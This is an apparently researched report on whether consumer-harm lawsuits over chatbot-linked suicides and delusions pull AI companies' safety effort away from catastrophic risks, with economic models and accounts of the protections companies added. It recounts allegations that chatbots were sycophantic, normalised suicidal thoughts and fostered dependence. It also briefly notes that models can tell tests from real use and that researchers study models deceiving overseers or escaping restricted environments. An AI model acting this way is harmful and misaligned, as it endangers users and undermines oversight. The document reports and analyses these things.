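# Whether consumer-harm litigation pulls AI safety effort away from catastrophic risks

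## What are the lawsuits, and what safety work might they displace?

In consumer-harm lawsuits against AI companies, users, families or US states seek to hold a developer responsible for injuries to people who used its product, nearly always a chatbot. The injuries include suicide, self-harm and delusion. The litigation began in October 2024 with a suit against Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play fictional characters. By December 2026 the main target was OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which faced 33 coordinated private suits in San Francisco and separate suits by nine states.

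OpenAI and its competitors also employ people to prevent much larger harms, such as a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon, or AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot easily stop. The lawsuits could draw staff, money and computing power away from that work, but they could also leave companies with skills and systems that help with it. Few companies publish what they spend on safety by type of risk, so most claims about these effects are inferences.

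### How the suits grew

Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had invested in the company. According to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, Garcia alleges that her son's conversations with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character were sexually explicit, and that the bot appeared to normalise his suicidal thoughts. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to rule that it did, and let the main claims proceed. A ruling for the company on that point could have stopped many later cases before anyone gathered evidence.

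No jury heard Garcia's suit. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* noted that the parties did not disclose the terms. The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported. The best-known early case therefore produced no finding on whether the chatbot caused the death, and outsiders cannot tell whether the companies promised any design changes.

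Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI on 26 August 2025, suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations or flagged them for human review, and that it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Its answer to the suit, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

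Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. Six concerned adults and one a 17-year-old, and four of the seven people had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", in the words of Fortune (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. One plaintiff, Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian, began by asking ChatGPT for help with emails and recipes. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that supports the plaintiffs, says he came to believe he had discovered new mathematics and at one point spent 300 hours with the chatbot over three weeks. Parental controls and age checks would not have helped him, because the alleged fault lay in how the model behaved towards all users.

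In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases from several California counties as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), docket number JCCP 5431. Coordination puts the exchange of evidence and the pretrial motions before one judge, while each family keeps its own claim. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 cases, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026), and Judge Ethan Schulman was presiding. No judge appears to have set a trial date.

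Other lawsuits are outside that proceeding, and they now cover a wider range of subjects. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful-death suit over two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). That same month, families of people killed or injured in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). The parents of a woman with epilepsy have sued over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly drew up for tapering off her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In *Gavalas v. Google*, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot helped plan a mass-casualty event.

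States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate complaints that share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states' primary charge is that OpenAI claimed, especially to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite suicide, violence, delusions, bad medical advice and the collection of children's data, and they add a shorter set of claims about autonomous agents. Many of their arguments repeat ones that states had used against Meta over social media. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a private firm that represents many of the families, also started with social media, opening in 2021 to sue over harm to young users.

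### The legal theories, and what plaintiffs want besides money

A plaintiff who claims negligence must show that the company owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and thereby caused the injury. In these suits, plaintiffs usually allege that the company tested too little before release or had weak guardrails afterwards. Duty is hardest to establish when the victim never used the product. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Some of the San Francisco families also rely on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as failing to take reasonable care. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

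Defective design is a strict liability claim, so plaintiffs need not prove carelessness. Courts ask whether the product was unreasonably dangerous, which in California means that it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. The petition for coordination lists the features that the families call defects: a persistent memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push towards longer conversations, and round-the-clock availability. Strict liability applies to products but generally not to services, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the courts agree, plaintiffs would lose the theory that is easiest for them to prove and be left with negligence.

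In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff alleges that the company knew, or should have known, of a danger and did not tell users about it. Internal documents matter a great deal in these cases because a memo in which an employee describes a risk is evidence that the company knew about it. OpenAI made a relevant public admission in August 2025, when it said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations as parts of the model's safety training degrade.

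Unlike the other three theories, deceptive-practices law does not require a state to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death, only that the company misled consumers. The states' evidence includes the age rating OpenAI chose for its app, its partly abandoned non-profit status, and a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which the states say it did not keep. The pledge is unusual evidence because it concerned research into controlling very advanced AI. Consumer-protection claims can therefore cover promises about catastrophic risk, at least where a company has made them publicly. But such claims address only whether the promises misled consumers, and a company can avoid them by promising less.

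Besides damages, many plaintiffs want injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. Garcia sought to stop Character.AI from training its models on children's data. The Raines asked for age verification, parental controls, regular audits by an independent monitor, and refusals that users cannot circumvent when they ask about suicide methods. State consumer laws generally allow attorneys general to seek injunctions too, along with civil penalties. Injunctions affect how companies allocate safety work more than damages do. A company can pay damages from its general funds, but it needs people to build an age-verification system, and those people may already have other work.

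### Two kinds of safety work

Consumer-protection work is safety work meant to prevent harm to individual users. Its staff include clinicians, policy writers, product designers, engineers and investigators. They write rules for how a model should respond to a person in distress and assemble test conversations to check whether it follows them. They train classifiers, which are smaller models that read conversations and flag signs of danger. They estimate users' ages, build parental controls, and review flagged accounts by hand.

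Much of the difficulty is that danger can build up over many messages. In the suit over Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who died at 15, the family alleges that ChatGPT moved from discussing a book about Marcus Aurelius to making dark philosophical statements, and weeks later agreed to his request to schedule social media posts to appear after his death. A test that scores one reply at a time could pass most of the replies in such a history. To catch the danger, staff need tests that run over many turns or sessions, and a rule for when the model should end the conversation or bring in a human.

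Catastrophic-risk work aims to prevent mass-casualty misuse and loss of control. To prevent misuse, biologists and security specialists test whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Engineers then train the model to refuse, build classifiers to detect dangerous requests, and hire outsiders to attack those defences. To study loss of control, researchers put models in situations where they could deceive their overseers, sabotage a task or escape a restricted environment, and record what the models do. They also monitor agents used inside the company and study models' internal computations for signs of hidden aims. Developers usually publish a policy, known as a safety framework, on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

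Consumer-protection and catastrophic-risk work differ in subject matter, but they use some of the same tools and may share teams. Tumbler Ridge shows how blurred the line can be. In later complaints, filed by September 2026, plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended referring the shooter's account to the authorities and that officials responsible for public relations overrode it. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputes this. Whether or not the allegation is true, the task was to read a flagged account, judge whether the person was planning violence, and decide whether to call the police. Reviewing the account of a user asking about nerve agents would take the same skills. The terms "consumer-protection" and "catastrophic-risk" describe the purpose of a piece of work, and a headcount of "safety staff" doesn't show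 how many hours go to each purpose.

### What the two could compete for

Consumer-harm work and catastrophic-risk work compete most obviously for specialist staff, but more for some specialists than others. A psychiatrist hired to advise on suicidal users would not otherwise have tested whether models help with virology, but an engineer who trains classifiers could do either job. If lawsuits pull staff away from catastrophic risks, they will mostly be people with general machine-learning skills, whom every other part of an AI company also wants.

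Safety teams also compete for computing power, both with product teams and with each other. They need it to run large sets of tests, train classifiers and repeat experiments. A classifier that reads every conversation on a service with hundreds of millions of users keeps using computing power for as long as the service exists.

Model training has limited room for new aims. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers shape its behaviour with further examples and rewards. Each new aim needs data, tuning and tests against all the others, because a change that makes a model more cautious about self-harm may also make it refuse harmless questions or break a behaviour that another team had fixed. Launch reviews are limited by time. If a company plans to release a model on a certain date, a new mandatory check on emotional dependence must fit alongside the checks for dangerous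 capabilities, shorten them, or delay the release.

Executives' time is the only resource with figures in the court papers. In their petition for coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight cases for trial would require depositions (sworn questioning before trial) of at least 20 corporate personnel, 15 experts and 25 lay witnesses, along with terabytes of documents. Altman is a defendant. This is what opposing lawyers expected in late 2025, and nobody has published the hours OpenAI has actually spent. The estimate also shouldn't be multiplied by the growth in cases, because coordination is partly meant to spare witnesses from answering the same questions repeatedly. Still, the burden probably falls on the small group who decided when GPT-4o was ready for release, and people in such posts also tend to decide whether a model is too dangerous to launch.

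### Displacement and transfer

Lawsuits displace catastrophic-risk work if the consumer-protection work they cause leaves a company doing less catastrophic-risk work than it would have done if nobody had sued. The amount displaced is *C*₀ − *C*₁, where *C*₀ is the amount of catastrophic-risk work the company would have done without the suits and *C*₁ is the amount it does with them. Comparing *C*₁ with the previous year's amount would not measure displacement.

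Displacement is the difference between the catastrophic-risk work a company does and the work it would have done without the lawsuits. Suppose a company had 100 people working on catastrophic risk last year and has 130 now, but would have had 150 if nobody had sued. Displacement is 20 people, even though the team grew by 30. Now suppose the team shrank from 100 to 80 because managers wanted faster releases, and would have shrunk just as much without the lawsuits. Displacement is then zero, although the cut may be alarming for other reasons. Displacement can also be negative, because a board frightened by lawsuits might raise the whole safety budget and leave the company doing more catastrophic-risk work than it otherwise would have.

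Transfer is the claim that skills, systems and procedures built for consumer protection also help with catastrophic risk. A company that learns to detect a suicidal user across forty messages may be able to adapt the method to detect someone who splits a request for a weapon into many innocent-looking parts. Whether it does so depends on how similar the problems are and whether the teams share code and data.

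Displacement and transfer can both happen at the same company in the same year. In the earlier example, the suits kept 20 people from catastrophic-risk work. If the systems built for consumer protection save the catastrophic-risk team the labour of 5 people, the team has lost the labour of 15 on balance. If they save it the labour of 30, it has gained 10. Evidence of a shared tool or a reassigned engineer therefore supports one effect without ruling out the other. The net effect depends on their relative size and timing, since a team feels the loss of an engineer at once but may wait a year before a borrowed system is useful.

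Measuring transfer also requires a comparison with what companies would have done without the lawsuits. If a company would have built the same monitoring system for its biosecurity team anyway, the system is not a benefit of the lawsuits. Even the managers who assign staff and computing power could only estimate what they would have done.

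## How could suits over one harm reduce work on another?

The standard theory of how a reward for one task can reduce effort on another comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Their first example is a dispute about paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both could be right, because pay for a measured task can raise a worker's total effort while drawing effort away from unmeasured tasks.

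An AI company is in a similar position to the teacher. Consumer harm is comparatively easy to observe. A family knows that a child has died, and its lawyers can obtain the conversations. When catastrophic-risk work succeeds, no catastrophe happens, but a careless company may also go years without one. Testing doesn't fully solve this problem. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that evidence about AI risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. It also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. A court or an investor therefore has little evidence for judging a catastrophic-risk team, and even the company's own executives may struggle to judge it. Other industries have had the same problem. At BP's refineries, for example, managers watched injury rates more closely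 than the danger of explosions.

In this theory, however, effort moves away from a hard-to-measure task only if the two tasks also compete, meaning that more effort on one makes effort on the other harder. A teacher with a fixed school day has to take an hour of test practice from something else. But if basic skills make essay-writing easier to teach, rewarding teachers for basic skills could lead to more essay-writing as well.

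Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case, in which a worker can move attention freely between tasks. Suppose a homeowner offers a builder a bonus for finishing on time but can't measure how careful the work is. The builder puts all effort into speed. If the homeowner values care highly enough, a fixed price with no bonus is the better contract. AI companies are unlikely to be able to move effort this freely, since a virologist can't quickly switch to designing parental controls.

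### A worked example

Let *x* be the amount of consumer-protection work a company does and *y* the amount of catastrophic-risk work. The company gains *a* from each unit of *x* and *b* from each unit of *y*. These rewards cover whatever its managers care about, including the damages they avoid. The company chooses *x* and *y* to maximise

*ax* + *by* − (*x*² + *y*² + 2*gxy*)/2

The first two terms are the rewards and the last is the cost. The squares make each extra unit of work dearer than the one before, as it would be if the company hired the most suitable people first. The number *g* describes how the tasks interact. If *g* is positive, they compete, and each unit of consumer protection makes catastrophic-risk work more expensive. If *g* is negative, each makes the other cheaper. (It must lie between −1 and 1, or the problem has no single best answer.)

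The company adds work of each kind until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. For consumer protection this means *a* = *x* + *gy*, and for catastrophic-risk work *b* = *y* + *gx*. Solving the two equations gives

*y* = (*b* − *ga*)/(1 − *g*²)

Lawsuits raise *a* because protecting consumers now also saves the company from paying damages. Suppose *b* is 3 and the suits raise *a* from 2 to 4.

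| Value of *g* | Consumer protection, *x* | Catastrophic-risk work, *y* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (tasks compete) | 0.67 → 3.33 | 2.67 → 1.33 | 3.33 → 4.67 |
| 0 (no interaction) | 2 → 4 | 3 → 3 | 5 → 7 |
| −0.25 (tasks help each other) | 2.93 → 5.07 | 3.73 → 4.27 | 6.67 → 9.33 |

The same lawsuits halve catastrophic-risk work in the first row, leave it unchanged in the second and increase it in the third, depending on the sign of *g*. Total safety work grows in all three rows, so a company could truthfully say it was doing more safety work than ever while its catastrophic-risk work fell by half.

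A negative *g* represents transfer, and a positive *g* represents displacement through shared staff. A real company has no single *g*, because the value differs between specialists and may turn from positive to negative once engineers finish a system both teams can use. Outsiders can't estimate it, so the numbers in the table are only illustrations.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derived the best reward for a measurable task when nobody can reward the other task directly. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, the best reward for a unit of *x* is its public benefit minus *g* times the public benefit of a unit of *y* that the company doesn't already count. If both benefits are 4, the best reward is 2 when *g* is 0.5, and 5 when *g* is −0.25. Damages equal to the full harm would be too high if the tasks compete and too low if they help each other.

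This would be a poor reason to reduce damages today. Nobody has measured *g*, and courts set compensatory damages to cover a plaintiff's loss, so cutting them would leave families uncompensated and chatbots less safe. Catastrophic-risk work can be protected without changing the suits, either by rewarding it directly, which raises *b*, or by separating the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two workers should give the most easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. An AI company could similarly give its catastrophic-risk team its own staff and computing power, and forbid other teams to borrow them. That would stop the competition for engineers' hours, but both teams would still need room in the same model's training and time before the same launch, and executives would still decide how large each team should be.

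### Fixed and growing budgets

The company in the table can expand its safety work whenever the rewards justify it. A company with a fixed number of safety staff can't, so even tasks that don't otherwise interact will compete for staff time.

In the middle row, where *g* is 0, a company with 5 units of staff assigns 2 to consumer protection and 3 to catastrophic risk before the suits. When *a* rises to 4, the company's best division becomes 3 and 2, so the suits displace one unit of catastrophic-risk work. If the company expands to 6 units, the suits displace half a unit, and if it expands to 7, they displace none. A larger budget therefore prevents all displacement only if it grows by as much as the new consumer-protection work requires.

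A strict limit on total work can even outweigh a negative *g*. In the bottom row, if the company holds its total at 6.67 units, the suits reduce catastrophic-risk work from 3.73 to 2.93, although each task makes the other easier. So the sign of *g* determines whether suits increase or reduce catastrophic-risk work only when the company can expand its total.

The largest AI companies can probably afford to work on both harms. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a post about the company's share prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put its funds on hand at about $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised. A company with that much money could hire a child-safety team without dismissing any biologists. Experienced engineers and computing power are harder to add quickly, and a launch date may leave no extra time. If the theory is right, displacement should be worst in the months after a wave of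 suits and ease as the company hires and builds. The loss would be permanent only if something kept limiting safety work, such as a chief executive who gives safety a fixed share of computing power regardless of what the courts demand.

### The judgment-proof problem

So far we have taken *b*, the reward for catastrophic-risk work, as given. A well-known reason to expect it to be too low is that a company can be judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the full damages for a harm and so isn't fully deterred from causing it.

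Suppose a company's models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $20 trillion in harm. The expected cost to society is $20 billion a year, and it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the danger. But a company worth $2 trillion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $2 billion a year. An owner who cared only about money would spend no more than $2 billion a year on prevention. The remaining $18 billion a year of expected harm falls on other people.

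The 0.1% is invented, but the $20 trillion has a rough precedent. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and compares it with $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina. A company worth $2 trillion might be able to pay for a disaster of Katrina's size, in which case the law could deter it fully. The problem is therefore most severe for disasters as large as a pandemic or larger, and much milder for, say, an attack on one region's power grid.

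Even $2 billion is a generous estimate of what victims could collect, because most of a company's market value reflects profits that investors expect in the future. Those expectations would collapse if the company's model had just helped to start a pandemic. The prospect of that loss would still deter the owners, but victims could collect far less than the owners lost. The threat of liability would also deter the owners less if the disaster would ruin them even if no court held the company liable.

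Consumer suits are small enough for the same company to pay in full. If 1,000 families each won $10 million, it would owe $10 billion. The law would then make the company count every dollar of harm to those families, but at most ten cents of each dollar of harm in the $20 trillion catastrophe.

This imbalance doesn't prove displacement, though it is often part of the argument for it. A judgment-proof company neglects catastrophic risk whether or not families sue. Paying the 1,000 families would only reduce what it had left to lose from $2 trillion to $1.99 trillion, and its expected loss from $2 billion a year to $1.99 billion. The judgment-proof problem keeps *b* low, but the suits can reduce catastrophic-risk work only if the two tasks compete or share a limited budget.

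*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental liability that found strong signs that limited assets change companies' behaviour. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks. The review also describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. In that model, a company may take more care than is efficient if the main threat to its survival is a damages award, but it takes even less care than its limited assets would predict if the main threat is poor profits. An AI company that expects to fail unless it keeps up with its rivals would be closer to the second case.

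Trout also distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt strangers. Customers can avoid a product they think is dangerous, so the company has some reason to protect them even without lawsuits. People who catch an engineered virus may never have bought anything from the company, so liability matters more for protecting them. But liability is also least able to deter harm on that scale. The distinction is weaker for chatbots than for power tools, because customers can avoid only the dangers they can see. Many of the parents who are suing say they did not know what their children were discussing with a chatbot.

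Insurance could in principle correct the company's incentives. An insurer that covered the whole $20 trillion would have to charge at least $20 billion a year on average, and could charge less if the company made its models safer. The company would then pay the full expected cost every year, before any disaster. But as Trout points out, a judgment-proof company has no reason to buy insurance against damages it would never have to pay, so a government would have to make insurance compulsory.

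Insurers would also need enough money. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). The warning confirms that Anthropic isn't counting on insurers to pay for such an incident. Companies list risks freely in a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue over omissions, so the warning doesn't show how likely an incident is.

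Insurance has already failed to fully cover much smaller sums. Anthropic's policies did not pay for all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). In 2025, Semafor reported that OpenAI had perhaps $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though accounts of the figure differed.

Friedman proposes making the other leading AI companies pay whatever the responsible company can't, with the riskier ones paying more. Five companies worth $2 trillion each could lose $10 trillion between them, so the industry would bear $10 billion of the $20 billion annual expected cost. Each company would also have a reason to watch the others. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme works only if courts would hold the responsible company liable. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has instead proposed punitive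 damages in smaller cases.

### What liability does to safety investment as a whole

Lawsuits might also affect catastrophic-risk work by changing how much a company invests in safety of every kind. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each business over the fee. The businesses then decide whether to add safety training of their own before competing for customers.

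In the basic version, only the businesses bear the cost of accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. In an extension, Tsoy makes the developer liable too and finds two opposing effects. Liability makes accidents more expensive, so preventing them becomes more worthwhile. But it also makes the trade less profitable, so the businesses sell less. With fewer sales on which accidents could happen, a safer model prevents fewer of them.

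Liability can raise or lower safety investment, depending on how much of the new cost safety work can reduce. Let *U* be the cost per sale that safety training can't reduce, including ordinary production costs, and let *V* be the accident cost that it can. If the highest price any customer would pay is 1, safety investment rises and falls with (1 − *U*) × *V*. Suppose *U* is 0.40 and *V* is 0.05, so the product is 0.030. A liability rule that adds 0.05 to *U* and 0.02 to *V* raises the product to 0.0385, and investment goes up. A rule that adds 0.20 to *U* and only 0.005 to *V* lowers it to 0.022, and investment goes down.

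Consumer suits add both costs that a company can reduce by making its product safer and costs that it mostly can't. For example, it can reduce its exposure by training a model to stop discussing suicide methods with teenagers. It can't do much about the cost of defending itself against claims over deaths that its chatbot didn't cause, and with hundreds of millions of users, some such claims are inevitable. On Tsoy's reasoning, suits do more for safety when courts can distinguish harm a chatbot caused from harm it didn't. Moving an existing liability from the businesses to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer passes the cost back to them.

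Tsoy's results don't apply directly to catastrophic risk, which the paper explicitly excludes. The model covers smaller errors that become steadily rarer as a developer collects more safety data. An appendix allows for several kinds of safety, but it assumes that their costs are separate, so work on one never makes another more expensive. In terms of the earlier example, Tsoy assumes that *g* is 0. That assumption rules out displacement through shared engineers or computing power, so the model provides no evidence that such displacement doesn't occur in practice.

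Consumer suits could still reduce work on other harms if they add costs that no safety work can remove. Sales would then fall, and with them the return on every kind of safety investment in the model. Tsoy doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the equations. The effect on catastrophic-risk work at a leading developer is probably weak. Such a company has large reserves, and its reasons for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen have little to do with how many travel bookings its customers handle.

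### Reputation, staff motives, regulation and competition

The worked example holds *b* at 3 while the suits raise *a*, and the judgment-proof arithmetic counts only damages. Both leave out other things that affect how much catastrophic-risk work a company does, including reputational losses, competition between the businesses that use the model, minimum safety standards, and the staff's own aims. Tsoy includes the first three but not the last.

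Concern for reputation could protect work on catastrophic risks. A company that has been in the news over teenage suicides may be more afraid of any further scandal, and so place more value on its safety work on weapons and cyberattacks. In the first row of the table, *b* would have to rise from 3 to 4 to cancel the whole effect of the suits. But companies in the industry share a reputation, and each has too little reason to protect it because part of the benefit goes to competitors. A major AI accident, which Trout compares to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, would damage every company in the industry, including the careful ones.

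Some people also do catastrophic-risk work because they think it matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for this by assuming that workers enjoy their jobs up to a point and will put in some effort for a fixed salary. Nolan noted that Anthropic's prospectus acknowledged concern about catastrophic risks "within our organization". Such motives raise *b* independently of the law, and they could explain why a judgment-proof company does far more of this work than its expected damages would justify. They help less when executives decide how to divide computing power, because even a committed researcher who works late can't run experiments without it.

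A regulator could require a minimum amount of catastrophic-risk work. With a minimum of 2.5 units in the first row of the table, the company does 2.5 units after the suits instead of 1.33, and 2.75 units of consumer-protection work instead of 3.33. The rule prevents most of the displacement but leaves users with somewhat less protection. In Tsoy's model, too, minimum standards never reduce total safety investment, though very strict ones can drive the developer out of the market. But Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce the standards perfectly. If a regulator can check only that a company ran a test, and not whether the test would have caught a dangerous model, the company may again put its effort into the part that someone measures.

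Competition can increase or reduce investment in safety. Tsoy finds that businesses competing for customers generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The developer, by contrast, may invest too little, since the fees it negotiates don't pay it for the full benefit. Friedman is more pessimistic about developers, arguing that each fears a less careful rival will overtake it if it moves staff and computing power from capabilities to safety. Anthropic similarly warned investors that delaying or restricting a model for further testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Under that kind of pressure, a company may make time for new consumer-protection checks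 by shortening its other tests rather than postponing a launch.

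## What have companies built since the suits began?

ChatGPT already had some protections for suicidal users when the Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI published the day of the suit, said the company had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions. ChatGPT also gave suicidal users a crisis line number and suggested breaks during very long sessions. Human reviewers looked at the accounts of people who seemed to be planning to hurt others. But OpenAI alerted nobody when a user was at risk of suicide, offered no parental controls, and did not estimate users' ages. It changed all three over the next year.

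### New protections in ChatGPT

A week after the suit, OpenAI said it was beginning to use its reasoning models, which spend longer working out a reply, for some conversations that showed acute distress. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company believed these models applied its safety rules more consistently.

OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the teenager's account then shows less graphic content and less sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off its voice, memory and image features. When software detects signs that the teenager may be considering self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case and contacts the parent if the distress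 looks acute. The controls cover only teenagers who agree to link their accounts, and a teenager can later unlink them, though OpenAI then tells the parent. The controls would not help a teenager who hides their chatbot use from the family, a situation several of the suits describe.

Age prediction has partly filled that gap since January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. If the user is probably a minor, or the estimate is unclear, ChatGPT applies the teenage content limits without a parent's involvement. Adults misclassified as minors can verify their age by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. Alerts to parents still require linked accounts.

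In May 2026, OpenAI added an optional alert for adult users, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user names one adult, who must accept within a week. When software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person, and a reviewer then decides whether to do so. OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour. The contact learns only that self-harm came up and receives none of the conversation.

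That same month OpenAI described "safety summaries", short temporary notes that carry warning signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others from one conversation into later ones. A request that looks harmless on its own may look different if the user talked about dying in a conversation the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says the company might try similar methods on biological and cyber risks.

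In August 2026, OpenAI combined several of these measures in ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically covers users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the age model judges to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents with linked accounts can also receive alerts about eating disorders.

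OpenAI's tests changed too. From October 2025 its standard checks for new models included emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, and in 2026 it added tests of teenage safety to its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented another set of test conversations, written with more than 80 licensed experts, which covers matters such as everyday stress as well as emergencies. Each new model must go through the standard checks, so they keep taking up time before launches, whereas parental controls are mostly finished once engineers have built them.

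### Character.AI, Meta, Google and Anthropic

Character.AI restricted minors most severely. By September 2025 it had added a separate version for under-18s and a feature called Parental Insights (Nolan, 2025, *AI chatbots are harming young people. Regulators are scrambling to keep up*). In October it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. That is a much larger sacrifice for Character.AI than it would be for OpenAI, because those conversations are Character.AI's main product.

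Meta acted after press reports in August 2025 that its chatbots had held "flirty" conversations with children. It said it would block discussions of self-harm with teenagers and limit the AI characters they could use, according to NTD's *OpenAI Adds Parental Controls to ChatGPT Following Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. By August 2026 teenagers needed a parent's approval to use the characters, as ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* noted. (ITIF is a technology policy think tank in Washington.)

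Before any family sued an AI company, Anthropic had barred under-18s from its chatbot, Claude, and had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. For Google and Anthropic, the best evidence of recent change comes from outside tests of their models. The suits against Google have continued. Euronews' *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide* (2026) reported a new one in November.

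### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress and how much a recent update had improved the chatbot's replies. The percentages below come from that publication. The numbers of people assume 800 million weekly users, roughly the total at the time.

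| | Suicidal planning or intent | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Approximate number of people | 1.2 million | 560,000 | 1.2 million |
| Drop in unwanted replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Drop in unwanted replies to hard cases, compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |
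| Score on OpenAI's automated tests, before and after | 77% → 91% | 27% → 92% | 50% → 97% |

The groups overlap, so the numbers of people can't be added together. The numbers also depend heavily on how well OpenAI's software recognises distress. Suppose 1,500 of every million users are planning suicide, and the software flags all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would flag about 2,500 people, of whom about 1,000 would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty and warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

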